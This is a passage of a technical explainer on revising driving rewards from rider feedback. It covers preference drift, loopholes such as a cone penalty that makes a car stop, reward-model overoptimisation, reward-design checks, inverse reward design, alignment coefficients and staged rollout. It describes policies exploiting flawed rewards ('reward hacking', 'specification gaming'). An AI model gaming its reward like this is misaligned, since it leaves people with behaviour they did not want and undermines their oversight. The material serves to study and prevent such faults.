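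One of their cautious objectives accepts only behaviour that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction. A moving car can't be inactive, so a default driving style would have to replace inaction as the baseline. If the gentle style is the default, the brisk style fails because the original rider scores it 2 and the gentle style 5. A slightly quicker style that she would score 5.2 at first and 6 later would pass. This rule seems sensible for driving, although it would rule out changes that she would dislike at first but later be glad of.

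The argument rests on small invented examples, none about driving, in which the designer knows exactly how preferences will change. It applies weakly to a system like QuickLAP, whose planner looked only five time steps ahead in the simulations, but it would matter for a car trained on months of customer ratings or repeat bookings.

### Getting used to a brisk car

A car could shift a rider's preferences without any such training. Suppose a revision makes the driving slightly brisker and she doesn't object. The system counts her silence as approval, so the next revision makes the driving a little brisker again. As Feng points out, a vehicle that adapts to its user helps produce the behaviour it observes.

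When a user stops correcting the car, she may have come to enjoy its driving style, stopped noticing it, begun to trust the car more, or given up on correcting it. Schwager and colleagues were right to measure satisfaction as well as interventions, because a fall in interventions alone would fit all of these explanations.

Trust needs separate attention because it can grow faster than the car's competence. Feng distinguishes people's reported trust, their willingness to delegate, their actual use of the system and their understanding of its limits. After two hundred uneventful brisk rides, the rider has seen that the car can handle ordinary traffic, but she has learned little about how it would respond if a worker stepped out from behind a digger. Those rides may still persuade her to accept a smaller gap.

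Feng treats adaptation over repeated use as an open research problem, and the short driving studies described so far can't resolve it. Researchers could have one group ride in cars with a fixed brisk style and another in cars with a fixed gentle style for several weeks, then ask both groups to compare the two styles as passengers. If the brisk group's preferences had shifted towards brisk driving, another month of gentle riding would show whether the change lasted. Researchers could also ask riders which situations they expect the car to handle, then check the answers against its record to see whether their trust was justified.

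A system could treat a rider's silence differently depending on what is at stake. If the car has started cornering a little more gently and the rider says nothing, it can reasonably carry on. But it should ask her before reducing the room it leaves around other people, even within the safety limits.

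## Finding out whether a revised reward is better

People judge a revised reward on the driving that prompted the revision. A policy trained to maximise the new reward can then end up in situations that nobody has watched. If some behaviour there earns more than the driving people wanted, the revision has replaced one fault with another. Knox and colleagues call such flaws *loopholes*. They dislike the usual terms for reward exploitation, "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", because these imply that the agent is to blame for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

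### A cone penalty that stops the car

In an invented example, the rider complains that the car passes too close to the cones, so developers raise the weight on closeness. Finishing the route earns 100 points, and stopping for good earns 0. Closeness to the cones totals 10 over a close pass and 4 over a wide one, and the reward subtracts that total times the weight. A wide pass also loses 10 points for smoothness.

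| Cone weight | Pass close | Pass wide | Stop before the cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 86 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| 25 | −150 | −10 | 0 |

With a weight of 1, the car passes close. The developers show the rider clips of a close pass and a wide pass, and she picks the wide one. For the reward to match her choice, the wide pass's score, 90 − 4w, must exceed the close pass's score, 100 − 10w, so the weight w must be above 1.67. Her choice sets no upper limit, so a weight of 25 fits it as well as a weight of 5. But with a weight of 25, both passes score below zero, and the retrained car stops before every site. Nobody had judged a stop because the old car never made one.

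Comparing the wide pass with a stop would give the missing upper limit on w, because the pass scores higher only if w is below 22.5. But that limit depends on the length of the site. If the cones go on for five times as long, closeness on a wide pass adds up to 20, and the car stops at any weight above 4.5. A weight of 5 would therefore work at the site where the rider gave her feedback but fail at the longer one.

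### Optimising a learned reward too far

A learned reward model has the same weakness, because its predictions are least reliable where its training data contains few judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its judgements, and optimised text against those models. The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

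When they generated many answers and kept the one that the learned model scored highest, the gold score followed roughly

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the text from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. With α = 1 and β = 0.1 (invented values), the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to 0 when d is 10. Larger reward models and more data helped. The constants don't carry over to driving, but the shape is a warning against treating a rising reward as proof of better driving.

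In *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) later showed that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy that falls far short of the best one, mainly because optimisation changes which situations the policy encounters. They also proved that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a good policy even in the worst case, but developers of a driving reward would rarely know whether their error was low enough.

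*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) suggests treating learned rewards as aids to training a policy, not as specifications to optimise. This is sensible advice for a revised driving reward, but developers still need a way to decide which revision to keep.

### Eight checks on a driving reward

Knox and colleagues devised checks that need little or no training. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, and one that fails any of the others may have one. The roadworks examples in this table are invented.

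| Check | How a reward might fail it at roadworks |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | It pays the car to stay in the middle of the lane, which discourages moving over |
| Wrong order of preference | Driving well and then hitting a barrier scores more than staying parked |
| Wrong risk tolerance | Passing workers scores more than waiting, even at a high risk of hitting one |
| Learnable loophole | The car circles before the site to collect progress points repeatedly |
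| Missing attribute | It has no term for workers |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms, for cones and for roadworks, penalise the same gap |
| Trial-and-error design | Developers adjust the weights until one learning algorithm does well |
| Incomplete description | The developers don't state the time limit, so nobody can work out whether stopping pays |

*Shaping* means rewarding a way of driving in the hope that it leads to the desired outcome. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications they examined. They studied 10 of the 19 in detail, usually with the authors' help. For nine of these, they could calculate the total reward for two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it stays parked.

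Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total than the parked car. In an early CARLA reward, each metre of progress added 1 point and total damage to the car subtracted 0.00002 points. A drive that crashed after 500 metres scored 501, while the parked car scored 0.

The other two rewards ranked the pair correctly, so the researchers calculated how often the car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. One of the two covers a short turn across a junction. It takes 0.01 points per time step and 10 for a collision, and pays 1 for getting across. With steps of 0.2 seconds, a successful 4-second turn scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10 − 0.1 = −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit scores −1. If p is the share of turns that succeed, driving and waiting are equal when

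0.8 × p − 10.1 × (1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. Driving therefore wins even if 16% of turns end in a crash. Each turn is about 20 metres long, so that is roughly one crash every 110 metres.

The collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to make waiting better than turning whenever more than one turn in 100,000 ends in a crash. That would still allow a crash every 2,000 km, close to the rate the researchers estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the strictest of the nine rewards favoured driving at about 2,000 times those teenagers' crash rate.

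One of the nine came from a racing game and shouldn't be held to that standard. The others came from simulators, where a low penalty is useful because a half-trained car that loses thousands of points per crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty to its proper value as the car improves. Their 2021 paper covers older, hand-written rewards, but anyone can repeat the calculation on a new one, and LLM-written rewards need this check at least as much.

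The loophole check is especially useful for revised rewards. Developers take a drive with the unwanted behaviour, change only that behaviour, and compare the two totals. With a cone weight of 25, the drive with the stop scores 0 and the same drive with a wide pass scores −10, so the reward encourages stopping and more training wouldn't remove the behaviour.

### Experts who tuned their way to a worse reward

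All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards used trial and error. They trained a car, looked at what it did and adjusted the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this process with 30 people who had experience of reinforcement learning, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher.

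The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Each participant chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

Fifty-three percent of participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants scored each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the points would add up. The roadworks program that gave a parked car 2 points at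 every step had the same flaw.

Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had *overfitted* their reward, meaning that one of their earlier rewards did clearly better under at least one of three standard algorithms. One person dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms for one that scored 1,031.

The 68% figure may overstate the problem. The threshold for "clearly better" was 20,000 points over 5,000 training episodes, which is only four extra steps without hunger per episode, and each participant's discarded rewards had three chances to pass it. But a larger experiment the researchers ran without people supports the finding. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings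 was only 0.07.

Revising a reward after feedback is a form of trial and error, but Knox and colleagues consider it appropriate if the driving has changed someone's understanding of what they want. A rider who sees the car speed past workers and asks it to slow down has supplied new information about the goal. Raising the braking penalty because the current algorithm learns to brake too slowly instead fits the reward to that algorithm, and the next one may not need the change. Developers can guard against this by training on the revised reward with a second algorithm, or at least with different settings, before they accept it.

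### Treating the written reward as evidence

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for *inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The method assumes that a developer checked the written reward only in certain situations, so it is evidence of what the developer intended and not a complete statement of it. By Bayes' rule,

P(intended | written) ∝ P(written | intended) × P(intended)

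The first factor on the right is high if training on the written reward in the situations the developer considered produces driving that also scores well on the intended reward.

Suppose workers stood among the cones at every site used in development, and the developer wrote a penalty for driving fast near cones. A developer who cared about the cones themselves would have been as happy with the result as one who cared about the workers. So if the two intentions were equally probable at first, they remain equally probable.

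At a new site, the workers are 50 metres beyond the last cone. Speeding up after the cones is worth 1 if the developer meant the cones and −5 if the developer meant the workers, while staying slow is worth 0.8 either way (invented values). The written reward is higher for speeding up, but a car using inverse reward design stays slow because speeding up is worth −2 on average when the two intentions are treated as equally likely.

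In the original experiments, an agent on a small grid avoided lava that was not on the map its designer had used. A version for driving would need to limit its caution, because a car that plans for the worst possible meaning of every unfamiliar object could again stop before each site. The method also wouldn't help if all the candidate intentions left out the workers.

Asking the developer what a reward is meant to do may be better than keeping the agent cautious indefinitely. Booth and colleagues mention a method by He and Dragan (2021) that searches for environments where a reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer. A developer who saw the workers beyond the cones could immediately explain what the penalty was for.

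### How closely a reward agrees with people

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a number for comparing a reward's ranking of drives with a person's. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y pairs that tie only for the person. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. It requires no "true" reward, only the person's rankings.

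The paper's example ranks four items. A safe trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. The fourth is a car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, so its average score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this risky car above the parked one, and a person would probably do the opposite. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

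The single disagreement is about accepting a crash on one trip in ten, but the coefficient gives it no more weight than a disagreement about two slightly different lane changes. Because a score of 0.67 may look respectable despite such a disagreement, developers should also check which pairs disagree.

The choice of drives matters just as much. In the cones example, weights of 5 and 25 both get a coefficient of 1 if the set contains only the close and wide passes. Adding a stop, which the rider likes least, leaves the coefficient for 5 at 1 but lowers the coefficient for 25 to −0.33. Muslimani and colleagues recommend drives with clearly different behaviour, and generated theirs by partially training agents on different rewards. In their grid task, a set of 12 gave similar results to a set of 1,200, but traffic varies far more than a 4-by-4 grid.

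Eleven practitioners chose the better of two finished rewards for the food-and-water task. They picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's own scoring rule, so it was more consistent than a rider's ranking would be.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, harder test. Another 11 practitioners set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, using clips that one of the researchers had judged. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the participant had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. With five or six people per group, the size of the difference is very uncertain (one-sided p = 0.042). The work was still laborious for participants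 who saw the coefficient, who changed their weights 44 times on average.

### Using agreement to choose or train a reward

Computing the coefficient requires no new training, so researchers can use it to reject poor revisions before training agents on them. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had an LLM write a batch of reward programs for a racing game. They scored each program against preferences from earlier rounds and trained agents only on the programs that best matched those preferences. A similar filter in REvolve could have selected four programs from each batch of 16 for training, eliminating most of its training runs.

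Nearly all the preferences in the racing system came from a VLM, so a program could pass the filter by making the same mistakes as the VLM. The filter also has no data in the first round, and later it may reject a program that produces driving unlike anything in the stored clips.

The 2026 paper also turns the coefficient into a training method called Soft-TAC. If g is the preferred drive's total reward minus the other's, the loss for one comparison is

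1 − tanh(α × g)

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, and α sets how steep it is. The loss never exceeds 2. With the usual loss for Bradley-Terry models, a reward that is wrong by 50 points on one comparison has a loss of about 50, so a single careless answer can pull the weights a long way. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, when α is very large, random mistakes don't change which reward is best, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In Gran Turismo, models trained with Soft-TAC also produced more distinct driving styles than models trained with the usual loss.

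The method protects a revision against careless answers, but their theory also shows that it does not protect against errors in situations that nobody has judged. If the answers contain no mistakes, every reward that orders all the judged pairs correctly is equally good under Soft-TAC. That includes the reward with the cone weight of 25 if nobody has judged a stop.

### Testing the driving before release

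Developers can set aside some preference comparisons before they revise anything, then see whether the new reward predicts them better. Suppose the old reward agrees with 70 of 100 held-out answers and the new one agrees with 78, gaining 14 agreements and losing 6. If the two rewards were equally good, at least 14 of those 20 changes would favour the new one about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. If developers check every draft against the same 100 answers, they will eventually pick one that fits them by luck.

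Held-out answers also come from old driving, and some may be out of date if the rider's preferences have changed. So after retraining, people need to compare the new policy's drives with the old policy's, as they did in each generation of REvolve. These comparisons would reveal the stop before the cones, but would probably miss a fault that appears once in 1,000 drives, because nobody would watch that many.

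Old complaints make useful test cases because each records a situation in which the car has already failed. Gajcin and colleagues keep every stretch that users marked in earlier rounds and retrain their correction network on the whole collection each time. A developer could likewise save the starting point of every complaint and run each new policy from there. This would catch a revision that improves how the car handles cones but brings back the harsh braking that users complained about a month earlier.

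In replay, a car can avoid passing too close to the cones by stopping before it reaches them, so each test should also check that the car gets through the site comfortably and in reasonable time. Replay doesn't test for problems that nobody has reported, and the result may be misleading if a recorded cyclist can't react to the new driving.

For that reason, safety scenarios should be *closed-loop*, meaning that the car's actions affect what happens next, including how simulated road users respond. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards except the checks by Knox and colleagues, which people must do by hand. It suggests generating critical scenarios automatically as a first step. At roadworks, a generator could vary when a worker steps out, how wet the road is and whether a digger blocks the view, then search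 for combinations that cause a crash.

A car can complete many test scenarios without crashing and still have a serious failure rate. If it completes 1,000 independent scenarios without a crash, a true crash rate of up to about 0.3% per scenario is still consistent with that result at 95% confidence. Errors in the simulator also affect the results. For example, a car can do well because simulated workers always look before they step into the road.

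### Releasing a revision in stages

A revision that passes these tests could go first to trained safety drivers, then to a small share of cars, and then to the rest. Developers would compare each group with similar cars still running the old version, and roll back to that version if complaints, takeovers or hard braking rose above a limit set in advance.

Releasing the revised reward to a few cars quickly reveals common problems. If the cars stop before every site, this will be clear within a day. Rare crashes take much longer to appear. With 100 cars each driving 100 km a day, an event that happens once per million kilometres would occur about once every 100 days, so a first week without a serious crash is little evidence that such crashes are rare. The cyclists and workers near those cars have also not agreed to take part in the trial.

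Restoring the old policy cannot undo a crash, and it may not bring back the old behaviour. If riders have corrected the new version for a month, their stored weights may suit only that version. Developers should save the policy, the reward and the riders' weights together so that they can restore all three.

### What UN Regulation No. 156 would require

UN Regulation No. 156 covers vehicle software updates in countries that apply it, which include those of the European Union but not the United States. The regulation requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing updates, and it counts changes to configuration parameters as part of an update. A package that changes reward weights in a car's planner would therefore seem to qualify as an update, as would a policy retrained on a revised reward.

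Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to assess and record whether it affects any system covered by the vehicle's official approval. The manufacturer also has to assess whether the update affects other systems needed for safe driving, or adds or changes functions. If a revision to automated steering would make the approval inaccurate, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority. A change that only makes the vehicle corner more gently might not require that, but the manufacturer would still have to assess it and document the reasons.

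The owner must be told what an update is for and how it changes the vehicle's functions. For updates sent over the air, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if installation fails. A revised reward needs a broader rollback, because an update can install correctly and still make the car stop before every set of cones. The regulation governs how manufacturers manage updates, so a test for good driving has to come from the rules for the particular automated system.

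It also doesn't fit well with a car that learns from its rider. When QuickLAP changes a weight after a spoken remark, nobody sends the car a package. One reading is that the manufacturer gets the learning system and the allowed range of its weights approved once, and later changes within that range aren't updates. The manufacturer would then have to show that the driving is acceptable across the whole range, because no one would review each rider's weights before the car used them.
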